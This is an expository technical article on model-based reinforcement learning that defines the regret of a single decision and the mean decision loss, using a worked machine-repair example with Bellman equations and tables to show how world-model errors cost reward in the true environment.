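# Regret and mean decision loss: measuring what an imperfect world model costs an agent in the real environment

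## World models, deployed policies and the cost of model error

A world model is a simulator in which an agent can act. After each action, it predicts what the agent would observe and what reward it would collect. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) includes this dependence on action in its definition. A program that generates plausible video of the future does not qualify unless it predicts how that future depends on the robot's actions.

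Agents are trained in such simulators because practice in the real environment is often impractical. Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, point out that data from physical environments may be scarce, slow to collect or costly, and that many of the situations an agent must handle are too dangerous to stage. An autonomous car, for example, cannot safely learn by trial and error among real pedestrians. A mistake in a simulator wastes only computing time. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent learned it from a fixed set of recordings and from practice inside a learned model, without interacting with the game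 itself.

The agent eventually leaves the simulator and acts in the true environment, the world it was meant for. Because of errors in the model, some actions that looked best in simulation are not best there. Two quantities measure the resulting loss. The regret of a decision is the reward lost through one badly chosen action, and the mean decision loss is the average of such regrets over a very long run.

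### Policies and values

At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes and negative for bad ones. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards before the current decision. A policy specifies which action to take, or the probability of taking each action, for every possible history. Training inside a world model aims to find the model-optimal policy, the one that earns the most reward in that model, but in practice only approximates it. Theoretical work usually assumes the exact optimum, so that any shortfall in the true environment comes from errors in the model rather than from imperfect training.

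An agent weighs rewards that arrive at different times using a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Hafner and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.997 for Dreamer 4, which raises that total to about 333 and gives distant rewards far more weight.

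Two definitions carry everything that follows. The action value $Q_\star(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and the best actions from then on. The optimal value $V_\star(h)$ is the expected discounted reward from $h$ onward if every action, including the present one, is the best. The Bellman equation ties them together:

$$Q_\star(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, V_\star(h')\,\big], \qquad V_\star(h) = \max_a Q_\star(h,a).$$

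Here $r$ is the next reward, $h'$ is the history extended by the new action, observation and reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability-weighted average over everything that may happen next. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, and the value of a situation is the value of its best action. These two values are defined in terms of each other, but because $\gamma$ is below 1, there is only one solution when rewards are bounded. It can be found by starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly.

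*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives the equation with states in place of histories. This is valid in a Markov decision process, where the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

The same equation applies inside a world model, with the model's probabilities and rewards in place of the true ones. This gives the values $Q_M$ and $V_M$. Every action therefore has a model value, $Q_M$, which the agent uses to choose, and a true value, $Q_\star$, which determines what the choice is worth.

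### A machine that wears out

All of this can be done by hand in a small example. A machine is either Good or Worn. Its operator can see which, and decides at each step whether to run or repair it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 1 | Good or Worn, each with probability 0.5 |
| Good | Repair | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 0.25 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −0.5 | Good |

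The discount factor is 0.9. One action drops out immediately. Repairing a Good machine pays nothing and leaves the operator in the same position one step later, so it is worth only 0.9 times the value of Good and cannot be the best choice there. The real decision is what to do with a Worn machine. Suppose for the moment that repair is right. The Bellman equation then becomes

$$V_\star(\text{Good}) = 1 + 0.9\,\big[0.5\,V_\star(\text{Good}) + 0.5\,V_\star(\text{Worn})\big],$$
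$$V_\star(\text{Worn}) = -0.5 + 0.9\,V_\star(\text{Good}).$$

Substituting the second line into the first gives $0.145\,V_\star(\text{Good}) = 0.775$, so a Good machine is worth 5.345 and a Worn one 4.310. The supposition holds, because running the Worn machine once and then repairing it is worth $0.25 + 0.9 \times 4.310 = 4.129$, which is less than 4.310. The best policy therefore runs the machine when it is Good and repairs it when it is Worn.

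Now suppose that a world model of this machine puts the probability of wear at 0.9 and has everything else right. Repair is a poor purchase in this model. A repaired machine gives on average 1.1 runs before it wears out again, where the true machine gives two. Running a Worn machine for ever is worth $0.25/(1-0.9) = 2.5$, and with that figure for Worn the value of Good solves

$$V_M(\text{Good}) = 1 + 0.9\,\big[0.1\,V_M(\text{Good}) + 0.9 \times 2.5\big],$$

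which gives 3.324. Repairing the Worn machine would be worth $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 3.324 = 2.492$, a hair less than 2.5. So the model recommends Run in both states. An agent that takes this policy into the true environment will at some point wear the machine out, and will then go on collecting 0.25 a step without ever repairing it.

### Why prediction error does not measure the cost

In the machine example, comparing the world model's one-step predictions with what happens does not show where the model leads to a bad decision. The model mispredicts only what follows from running a Good machine, and it still ranks the right action first in Good. In Worn, it predicts the reward and next state of both actions perfectly but ranks the wrong action first, because the value of a repair depends on how long the machine will then stay Good.

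The size of the error is no better a guide to how much reward the agent loses. A model in which the machine never wears out has a wear probability that is off by 0.5, more than the 0.4 of the model above, and it values Good at 10 and Worn at 8.5, nearly double the true figures. Yet its optimal policy is still to run the machine when Good and repair it when Worn, so the agent loses no reward. The policy for a Worn machine changes only when the assumed wear probability passes 8/9, or about 0.889. Two models that put it at 0.88 and 0.90 make almost identical predictions, but the first yields the best policy and the second yields one that never repairs the machine.

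Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that high predictive accuracy is in general neither sufficient nor necessary for ranking actions correctly. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two actions. A model can also assign every policy exactly the right value while placing all its probability on outcomes that never occur in the true environment, as may happen when the mispredicted details do not affect reward.

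If a world model's error is small in every state, and the discount factor is not too near 1, the actions it confuses must be close in value, so choosing the wrong one loses little. The loss can be much larger when the error is small only on average, because it is concentrated in states with little data. Lumbreras and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that seldom meets a pedestrian in its path. A model that wrongly ranked accelerating above braking in those moments could still have a very low average error.

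*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests how closely a world model's accuracy tracks an agent's success in a small grid world, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six matter to the task; the rest track things like a colour and a wandering distractor. The models have noise added to the relevant numbers, the irrelevant ones or both, and all use the same planner. Two models whose total prediction error differed by 1% reached the goal in 97% and 37% of episodes. Over 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, against −0.84 for a measure restricted to the relevant numbers. The demonstration is clear but somewhat staged, since the planner ignores the irrelevant numbers by design when it scores predicted states.

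Evidence from models that learn from images is less dramatic but closer to practice. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trained such models further in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. In each test state they fixed 128 candidate action sequences and executed every one in a physics simulator, which stood in for the true environment, so they knew which candidate was best. Further training lowered prediction error in all 18 combinations and significantly improved the choice of action in 7. In one combination, on a task with a cube, error fell by 23% and the chosen plan changed in 80% of states, but the new choice was better in 13% of states and worse in 16%, with ties in the rest. Training had removed errors that hardly affected the planner's choice, because the planner only compares the candidates' predicted costs,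 and an error that raises or lowers them all together does not change their order.

Errors shared by all actions can still affect how a planner ranks them. The planners in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) score a plan by its squared distance from a goal, and under such a score a common shift can alter the gaps between candidates. The shared part made up most of the prediction error in 14 of the paper's 16 pairs of model and task. In six of those 14, repairing only the action-specific part improved the ranking of actions more than repairing only the shared part, even though it left more total error. But in a separate study of another model, repairing the shared part helped more on two tasks.

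Training fits the model to predict well and the policy to earn reward, but the model's objective doesn't measure how much reward the policy earns. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network with limited capacity that must predict images. The network may use that capacity on the background, which covers most of the pixels, and neglect the small moving objects that matter for control.

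Optimising a policy in the world model makes matters worse. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. In both cases, the model's average error on recorded data is a poor guide to its error in the states that the trained policy will visit. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) ranks the exploitation of model errors as a greater risk than ordinary prediction error, because policy training amounts to a search for the simulator's weak points.

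Testing the policy in the model that produced it will not reveal the fault either, because training has fitted the policy to the errors that the test would need to detect (*World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, 2026). In the machine model, the policy that never repairs earns 3.324 from a Good start, and no other policy earns more. The loss appears only when the policy's actions are evaluated in the true environment.

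### Where the two measures come from

Statistical decision theory measures the loss from a choice by subtracting what it brought from the best that could have been obtained. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, defined the loss of an act as the income a person could attain by knowing which state of the world obtained, minus the income from the act chosen. Income here is an expected value, so the comparison is with someone who knows the state of the world but cannot predict chance outcomes, and the best act in that state has no loss even if it turns out badly.

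Savage knew that some people called this quantity "regret", but he disliked the word because it seemed to him charged with emotion and suggested that the person must eventually find out about the loss. His second objection applies well to the machine example, since an agent that never repairs the machine never finds out what a repair would have yielded.

Reinforcement learning adopted "regret" anyway and uses it in several senses, often for a total over a whole period of learning. Agent theory also applies the term to single choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) defines a normalised regret for one decision between two actions with given chances of success. Lumbreras and colleagues take the difference between the optimal value and the action value of the action that the model ranks first, both in the true environment, and note that this is commonly known as the regret of the current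 decision. In August 2026 they named the long-run average of these regrets along a single trajectory "mean decision loss". Averaging regret over time is a much older practice, and each term in the average is a loss in Savage's sense.

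## Calculating the regret of one decision

Calculating the regret of a decision takes three steps. First, find the action $\hat a$ that the world model ranks first after the history $h$. Next, look up the action value of $\hat a$ in the true environment. Then subtract it from the optimal value there:

$$\ell_M(h) = V_\star(h) - Q_\star(h,\hat a), \qquad \hat a \in \arg\max_a Q_M(h,a).$$

Since $V_\star(h)$ is the highest action value available after $h$, the regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\hat a$ is a best action. The calculation works for any history the environment can produce, whether or not the agent's choices would lead to it.

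In the machine example, the model with a wear probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 ranks Run first when the machine is Worn. In the true environment, Run is worth 4.129 and Repair is worth 4.310, so the regret is $4.310 - 4.129 = 0.181$. When the machine is Good, the model also ranks Run first. That choice is correct, so the regret is zero, even though the model undervalues a Good machine by about 2.

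The regret of 0.181 is the later loss from running a Worn machine instead of repairing it, minus the immediate gain. Running the machine gives a reward of 0.25 and repairing it gives a reward of −0.5, so running it gains 0.75 immediately. But running leaves the machine Worn at the next step, while repairing makes it Good, and the value of a Good machine is 1.034 higher than that of a Worn one. Discounted by one step, that difference is 0.931, which exceeds 0.75 by 0.181.

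Regret has the units of reward, so its size means little without the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every regret by 10. Adding a constant to every reward leaves regret unchanged, because it raises all action values equally. But it does change regret as a percentage of the optimal value, so these percentages can be misleading. A regret of 0.181 is about 4% of the optimal value of a Worn machine, but if every reward were higher by 1, all the values would rise by 10 and the same regret would be about 1.3%.

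### Only the present action can be wrong

An action value assumes the best actions from the next step on, so the figure of 4.129 includes a repair straight after the run. The agent trained in the faulty model never makes that repair and collects only 2.5, which is 1.810 short of the optimal value. That shortfall is ten times the regret because it is the value lost by following the agent's policy at every step from here on. The regret covers only the present decision, and a wrong decision at the next step has its own regret.

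Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate the distinction with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but half the time moves the agent permanently into a bad state, while abstaining gives no reward. They choose the value of the bad state so that eating once and then always abstaining is worth $\varepsilon$ less than abstaining now. An agent that eats at every opportunity loses $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is about $1.8\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. The action value of eating is therefore the value of eating once and then abstaining, which no fixed rule of behaviour can produce, because an agent whose rule is to eat in a given state will eat again whenever it returns to that state.

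Regret also differs from the amount the agent would gain by correcting this one decision and keeping its other habits. An agent that repaired the Worn machine once, and never again, would earn 2.977 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.477. The regret is smaller because it compares two futures in which the agent makes every later decision correctly, so if it skips the repair now, it soon makes it.

### Ties

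Sometimes two actions tie for the highest model value, so the model values alone don't determine which one the agent takes. Lumbreras and colleagues allow any fixed choice among the tied actions. In the machine example, a tie occurs when the assumed probability of wear is exactly 8/9, because both actions then have a model value of 2.5 when the machine is Worn. The agent has no regret if it chooses Repair and a regret of 0.181 if it chooses Run. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is half of that. A regret reported for a tied decision is therefore incomplete without the tie-breaking rule, unless it is the worst case over the tied actions. When actions tie for the highest value in the true environment, no rule needs to be reported, because they all have zero regret.

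### The decision margin

Whether an error in the model's values changes the choice depends on how close the competing actions are in value. The decision margin, also called the action gap in older work, is the action value of the best action minus that of the second-best. The margin in the model can differ greatly from the margin in the true environment. For a Worn machine, the true margin is 0.181, while the margin in the model with wear at 0.9 is 0.008.

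Lumbreras and colleagues note that an agent that estimates action values from noisy simulated runs may need very many runs to tell two nearly equal actions apart. In this model, where the margin is only 0.008, the agent would have to simulate about 640 repairs, each followed by the model's best actions, before the standard error of their average return shrank to the size of the margin. With fewer runs, it might well choose Repair by luck and so do better in the true environment than an agent that had solved the model exactly.

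When two actions tie for best, the margin is zero, even if a third action is much worse. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) uses a related quantity that avoids this, the optimality gap. It is the smallest difference, over all states, between the optimal value and the value of a suboptimal action. Tied best actions are excluded, so they don't make the gap zero. For the machine, the smallest difference comes from running it when Worn, which gives an optimality gap of 0.181.

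Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), used the gap to explain something practitioners had often seen: agents performing almost optimally while their value estimates were still far off. Once the error in a state is less than half the gap, the choice there is right, and making the estimates more accurate does not improve it. To prove this, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any action value after the history $h$, in either direction. Let $a^\star$ be the best action, $b$ any other action, and $g$ the true margin. The model can undervalue $a^\star$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and overvalue $b$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Hence

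$$Q_M(h,a^\star) - Q_M(h,b) \;\ge\; \big[Q_\star(h,a^\star) - \varepsilon\big] - \big[Q_\star(h,b) + \varepsilon\big] \;\ge\; g - 2\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below $g/2$, the right-hand side is positive and the model ranks $a^\star$ first. At exactly $g/2$ a tie is possible, so the inequality has to be strict. Farahmand's proof covers two actions, but the argument above works for any number of actions, because $b$ can be any action other than $a^\star$.

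When the error is too large for this guarantee, a similar argument still limits the damage. The model ranks $\hat a$ at least as high as $a^\star$, so

$$Q_\star(h,\hat a) + \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q_M(h,\hat a) \;\ge\; Q_M(h,a^\star) \;\ge\; Q_\star(h,a^\star) - \varepsilon.$$

Comparing the two ends shows that the regret, $Q_\star(h,a^\star) - Q_\star(h,\hat a)$, is at most $2\varepsilon$. Singh and Yee use this step in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) to derive a bound for whole policies.

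The regret of a wrong choice is also at least the margin, since every action other than the best is worse by $g$ or more. Its regret therefore lies between $g$ and $2\varepsilon$, so a wrong choice is impossible if $2\varepsilon$ is less than $g$. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a large gap between two actions makes the regret of taking the wrong one large but makes confusing them less likely.

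A wide margin protects a decision, so Bellemare and colleagues changed how a learner computes its values to widen the margin. In their version of the Bellman equation, an agent whose action leaves it in the same state always repeats that action. For a Worn machine, this lowers the value of Run from 4.129 to 2.5 and raises the margin from 0.181 to 1.810, while Repair remains the best action. The change protects against errors in the learner's value estimates, but it doesn't correct a wrong world model. It preserves the best actions of whatever model the learner is given, so Run is still the best action in the model with wear at 0.9.

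### Errors that cancel

The half-margin rule and the bound of $2\varepsilon$ are safe but can be very conservative. Half the margin of a Worn machine is 0.091. A model with the right rewards keeps both action values within that distance of the truth only if its probability of wear is between about 0.484 and 0.516, but it leads to the right action for every probability from 0 up to 8/9.

This is because both actions share most of the error. The next table shows the model's values for a Worn machine under different assumed probabilities of wear. An action's underestimate is its true value minus its model value, so it is negative when the model value is too high.

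| Assumed wear | Model value of Repair | Model value of Run | Underestimate of Repair | Underestimate of Run | Difference of the two | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.500 | 7.900 | −4.190 | −3.771 | −0.419 | Repair | 0 |
| 0.5 (true) | 4.310 | 4.129 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Repair | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.282 | 3.204 | 1.028 | 0.925 | 0.103 | Repair | 0 |
| 0.88 | 2.533 | 2.530 | 1.777 | 1.599 | 0.178 | Repair | 0 |
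| 0.9 | 2.492 | 2.500 | 1.819 | 1.629 | 0.189 | Run | 0.181 |
| 1 | 2.425 | 2.500 | 1.885 | 1.629 | 0.256 | Run | 0.181 |

With wear at 0.7, the model undervalues a Worn machine by 1.028 and a Good one by 1.142, but the regret is zero in both states. The error in the value of Repair is more than eleven times what the half-margin rule allows. But the value of Run is too low by almost as much, and only the difference between the two errors, 0.103, can affect the ranking. The choice changes when that difference passes the true margin of 0.181, which happens as the assumed wear passes 8/9. The regret then jumps from zero to 0.181 and stays there, however much worse the model becomes. The bound of $2\varepsilon$, by contrast, is 2.056 at a wear of 0.7, where the regret is zero, and 3.637 at 0.9, about twenty times the actual regret.

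When two actions lead to the same future, an error in the model's estimate of that future's value affects both equally. In the environment that Lumbreras and colleagues construct for their main proof, two of the three actions reset a clock, so their true values differ only by the difference in their expected immediate rewards. A model can therefore rank these two actions correctly however wrong its estimate of the value after a reset is.

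An exact identity separates the part of the error that matters from the part that cancels. Write $u(a) = Q_\star(h,a) - Q_M(h,a)$ for the underestimate of an action. Replacing each true value in the definition of regret by the model value plus the underestimate gives

$$\ell_M(h) = u(a^\star) - u(\hat a) - \big[Q_M(h,\hat a) - Q_M(h,a^\star)\big].$$

The regret is the underestimate of the best action, minus the underestimate of the chosen action, minus the lead that the chosen action has over the best one in the model. If there are only two actions and the model picks the wrong one, this lead is the model's own margin. For the Worn machine with wear at 0.9,

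$$1.819 - 1.629 - 0.008 \approx 0.181,$$

where the terms as printed add up to 0.182 because each has been rounded. With three or more actions, the truly best action may come third or lower in the model, and its distance from the top is then larger than the margin. Using the margin in place of the lead then gives an upper limit on the regret instead of its exact value.

Undervaluing the best action and overvaluing the chosen one both increase the regret, while an equal error in both leaves it unchanged. The last term subtracts the model's lead for the wrong action, but a larger lead does not lower the regret if the true values stay fixed, because the difference between the two underestimates grows by the same amount. In the last two rows of the table, the lead rises from 0.008 to 0.075 and the difference rises from 0.189 to 0.256, so the regret stays the same.

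### Other quantities called regret

Other quantities are also called regret, and results about them may not hold for the regret of one decision. Farahmand defines the regret of a whole policy as the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in question, averaged over starting states. For the agent that never repairs, starting with a Worn machine, that is the 1.810 calculated earlier rather than 0.181, the regret of one decision.

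The multi-armed bandit, the standard setting for studying learning by trial and error, is a set of options, or arms, with unknown average payoffs. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of regret, both based on an arm's shortfall, which is how far its average payoff is below that of the best arm. Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls over every pull the learner makes while exploring. Simple regret is the shortfall of the arm it recommends at the end. Suppose two arms pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average, and a learner tries each 50 times and then recommends the better one. Its cumulative regret is $50 \times 0.1 = 5$, and its simple regret is zero.

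Keeping either simple regret or cumulative regret low can keep the other high. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) cites a proof that simple regret after $n$ rounds is at least $e^{-C R_n}$, where $R_n$ is the expected cumulative regret and $C$ is a constant. So if a learner limits $R_n$ to a multiple of $\log n$, its simple regret can shrink no faster than some power of $1/n$. Successive Rejects, a strategy designed only for the final recommendation, makes simple regret shrink exponentially in $n$. To do this, the learner has to pull inferior arms often enough to rule them out, and each of those pulls adds to cumulative regret.

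An agent that trains in a world model and then acts without learning further is closer to the second case, because only the action it finally recommends counts, not the mistakes it made in training. In a bandit problem, however, pulling an arm does not affect which arms are available later or the rewards they give. Actions in the true environment can have such effects, so the regret of a decision there has to include them, and the discounted value of the next history accounts for them.

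Minimax regret compares policies when the environment is uncertain. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, credit the idea to Savage (1951). A policy's regret in an environment is the value of the best policy there minus the policy's own value. Its maximum regret is the largest such difference across the possible environments, and the minimax choice is the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the operator of a Worn machine does not know whether the probability of wear is 0.5 or 1, and must choose between always repairing when Worn and never repairing. Never repairing has a regret of 1.810 if the probability is 0.5. Always repairing has a regret of 0.395 if it is 1, since it then earns 2.105 instead of 2.5. The minimax choice is therefore to repair. Rigter and colleagues apply the criterion to world models by looking for the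 model whose optimal policies have the smallest maximum regret over all settings of the environment and all reward functions. These regrets are for whole policies, so even with a single known environment the criterion would not give the regret of one decision.

The regret of a decision depends on how much each option is worth on average, whereas in everyday speech people regret a choice after they learn how it turned out. Take a bet that wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. Accepting it is worth 0.8 on average and refusing it is worth 0, so accepting has a regret of 0 and refusing has a regret of 0.8. A person who accepts and loses will still wish they had refused, and has a hindsight regret of 1. Averaged over both outcomes, hindsight regret is 0.1 for accepting and 0.9 for refusing. Each figure is 0.1 higher than the regret of the decision, and this difference is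 the value of knowing the outcome before choosing. The regret of a decision leaves it out because no improvement in a world model can remove it if the outcome is truly random.

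## Calculating the average loss over a long run

An agent trained in a faulty model can repeat the same bad decision indefinitely. If it leaves a Worn machine unrepaired, it faces the same Worn machine at the next step, and its regret is 0.181 again. Lumbreras and colleagues define the mean decision loss, the long-run average of such regrets, as

$$\bar\ell_M(\mathcal F) \;=\; \liminf_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_M(h_t).$$

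A trajectory $\mathcal F$ is an infinite sequence of actions and the observations and rewards that follow them. Its first $t$ steps form the history $h_t$, and $\ell_M(h_t)$ is the regret of the action the agent chooses using the model after that history. Averaging the first $T$ regrets gives a running average that weights every step equally.

As $T$ grows, the running average often converges to one number, which is then the mean decision loss. If the average keeps oscillating instead, its lower limit, written lim inf, is the lowest value it approaches again and again, however long the run lasts.

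### The trajectory need not be the agent's own

The definition covers any reachable trajectory, one in which every observation and reward has positive probability in the true environment, given the history so far and the action just taken. The actions themselves can be arbitrary. After each history, the calculation uses the regret of the model's preferred action, even if the trajectory continues with a different one.

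In the machine example, the model with wear at 0.9 has a regret only when the machine is Worn, so its mean decision loss is 0.181 times the long-run share of steps spent in that state. If the agent acts on the model's recommendations, that share is 1 and the mean decision loss is 0.181. If a careful operator makes the decisions and repairs the machine whenever it is Worn, the machine is Worn a third of the time and the same model has a mean decision loss of 0.060. On another reachable trajectory, the operator runs the machine at every step and it never wears out, so the mean decision loss is 0. Each step has a probability of 0.5, so any finite stretch of this trajectory can happen, although the infinite sequence has probability zero. A figure for the mean decision loss therefore means little unless it is reported with the trajectory.

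The trajectory that Lumbreras and colleagues use for their results repeats one action, Wait, which is never the best action in the clock environment they construct. An agent with a perfect model would leave that trajectory at its first decision. Their theorem about decisions therefore describes what a model would recommend after those histories, not the loss of an agent that acts on the recommendations. This difference matters less if someone other than the agent can produce those histories, and Lumbreras and colleagues do warn of a sophisticated adversary.

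### Total value lost as a sum of regrets

Now let the agent act on the model's recommendations, so that the trajectory is its own. Write $V_\pi(h)$ for the expected discounted reward that its policy $\pi$ really earns after the history $h$ in the true environment. The total value lost is the optimal value at the start minus this amount, and it equals the expected sum of the regrets, each discounted by the time at which it occurs:

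$$V_\star(h_0) - V_\pi(h_0) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ell_M(h_t)\Big].$$

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which gives the regret at step $t$ as

$$\ell_M(h_t) = V_\star(h_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V_\star(h_{t+1}) \,\big|\, h_t\,\big].$$

We multiply each step's loss by $\gamma^t$, take the expectation and sum over all steps. Each step subtracts $\gamma^{t+1}V_\star(h_{t+1})$, and the next step adds it back. This leaves the optimal value at the start, $V_\star(h_0)$, minus the expected discounted sum of rewards, $V_\pi(h_0)$. If the sum stops after $T$ steps, a term $\gamma^T V_\star(h_T)$ is also left over, but it shrinks to zero as $T$ grows because the rewards are bounded.

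This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the lemma by the same cancellation in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists their paper among the first to state it for discounted rewards. They wrote it in terms of an action's advantage, which is the action value minus the value of the state. When the values are those of the best policy, the advantage is the negative of the regret. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) gives the form closest to regret, which sums value minus action value over the states that the other policy visits.

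The result holds for the machine. Starting from Worn, the agent has a regret of 0.181 at every step, so the discounted sum is $0.181/(1-0.9) = 1.810$, the shortfall found earlier. Starting from Good, the machine is still Good after $t$ steps with probability $0.5^t$, so the discounted number of steps spent in Good is $1/(1-0.45) = 1.818$. The discounted total for all steps is 10, which leaves 8.182 for Worn, and the discounted sum of regret is $8.182 \times 0.181 = 1.481$. This matches the difference between the optimal value from a Good start in the true environment, 5.345, and the 3.864 earned there by the policy that never repairs.

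Kakade and Langford apply the lemma with the two policies exchanged. They sum, over the best policy's visits, the gain from choosing the right action once and then returning to the old policy. For a Worn machine that gain is 0.477, as calculated earlier. The best policy repairs the machine, so from a Worn start it makes only 3.793 discounted visits to Worn, and $3.793 \times 0.477$ again comes to 1.81. The same loss is thus ten regrets of 0.181 or about four missed gains of 0.477. The regrets are more convenient for judging a deployed agent because they concern only the histories that the agent itself reaches, but calculating them still requires the optimal values after those histories.

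### Regret per step and reward per step

The mean decision loss weights all steps equally, so it calls for a different sum. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and the agent's policy has a stationary distribution $d$. This is a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same after one more step, and in the long run it gives the share of time that the agent spends in each state. Let $\bar r$ be the agent's average reward per step. Averaging the Bellman expression for the regret over $d$ gives

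$$\bar\ell \;=\; \mathbb{E}_d[V_\star] - \bar r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_d[V_\star] \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_d[V_\star] - \bar r,$$

because the next state has the same distribution as the present one. The mean loss is $(1-\gamma)$ times the mean optimal value, minus the reward per step. In the machine example the agent ends up in Worn for ever, so the mean loss is $0.1 \times 4.310 - 0.25 = 0.181$.

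The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into an amount per step. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use a similar identity for the policy's own values: $\bar r = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_d[V_\pi]$, whatever the discount factor. An agent that starts in a state drawn from $d$ has the same distribution over states at every later step, so its expected reward is $\bar r$ each time. Putting this into the formula for the mean loss gives

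$$\bar\ell = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_d\big[V_\star - V_\pi\big].$$

On the agent's own run, the mean decision loss is the total value lost, averaged over the states where the agent spends its time and scaled down to one step. For the machine, it is a tenth of 1.810, or 0.181.

A full history never occurs twice, so an agent in an environment that depends on the whole past has no stationary distribution over histories. The identity does not need one. Adding up the first $T$ regrets and cancelling as before gives

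$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[\ell_M(h_t)] = \frac{1-\gamma}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[V_\star(h_t)] - \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}] + \frac{\gamma}{T}\big(V_\star(h_0)-\mathbb{E}[V_\star(h_T)]\big).$$

The last term vanishes as $T$ grows because the values are bounded. The same holds without the expectations on almost every run. At each step, the actual result differs from the expected one by a bounded random amount that has mean zero given the past, and these differences average out over time.

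### The average-reward gap

The average-reward gap is the best long-run reward per step minus the agent's own. Under the best policy the machine is Good two thirds of the time and Worn one third, so the average reward is $\tfrac23 \times 1 - \tfrac13 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ per step. The agent that never repairs averages 0.25, so the gap is 0.25. The mean decision loss is lower, at 0.181, because a repair reduces reward now and increases it later, and discounting shrinks the later gain. The table shows how the mean decision loss changes with the discount factor if the agent still never repairs.

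| Discount factor | Mean decision loss | Total value lost from Worn | Average-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.536 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.181 | 1.810 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.243 | 24.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.249 | 249.3 | 0.25 |

Below a discount factor of 2/3, never repairing is the best policy in discounted terms, so an agent that never repairs has no regret but earns only half of what it could per step. In another example, from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent chooses between a printer loop that yields an average of 1 per step and a mail loop that yields 2. With a discount factor below about 0.803, it chooses the printer loop. It can have a perfect model and zero regret and still average 1 less per step than it would in the mail loop. Naik and colleagues consider a similar choice, between a reward of 1 now and 2 after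 five steps, and conclude that the discount factor changes the problem such an agent is solving.

As the discount factor approaches 1, the mean decision loss in the table approaches the gap, because $(1-\gamma)V_\star(s)$ approaches the best average reward attainable from the state $s$. The mean loss therefore approaches the average of those attainable rewards over the states where the agent spends its time, minus $\bar r$. This limit equals the gap if the agent could still attain the best average reward available at the start from every state where it spends its time. The Worn state meets this condition because the operator can always repair the machine.

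The policy also has to stay the same while the discount factor changes. In the model with wear at 0.9, running a Worn machine is optimal only if the discount factor is below 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent retrained in that model with a discount factor of 0.99 would repair the machine, and its mean decision loss would be 0 instead of 0.243.

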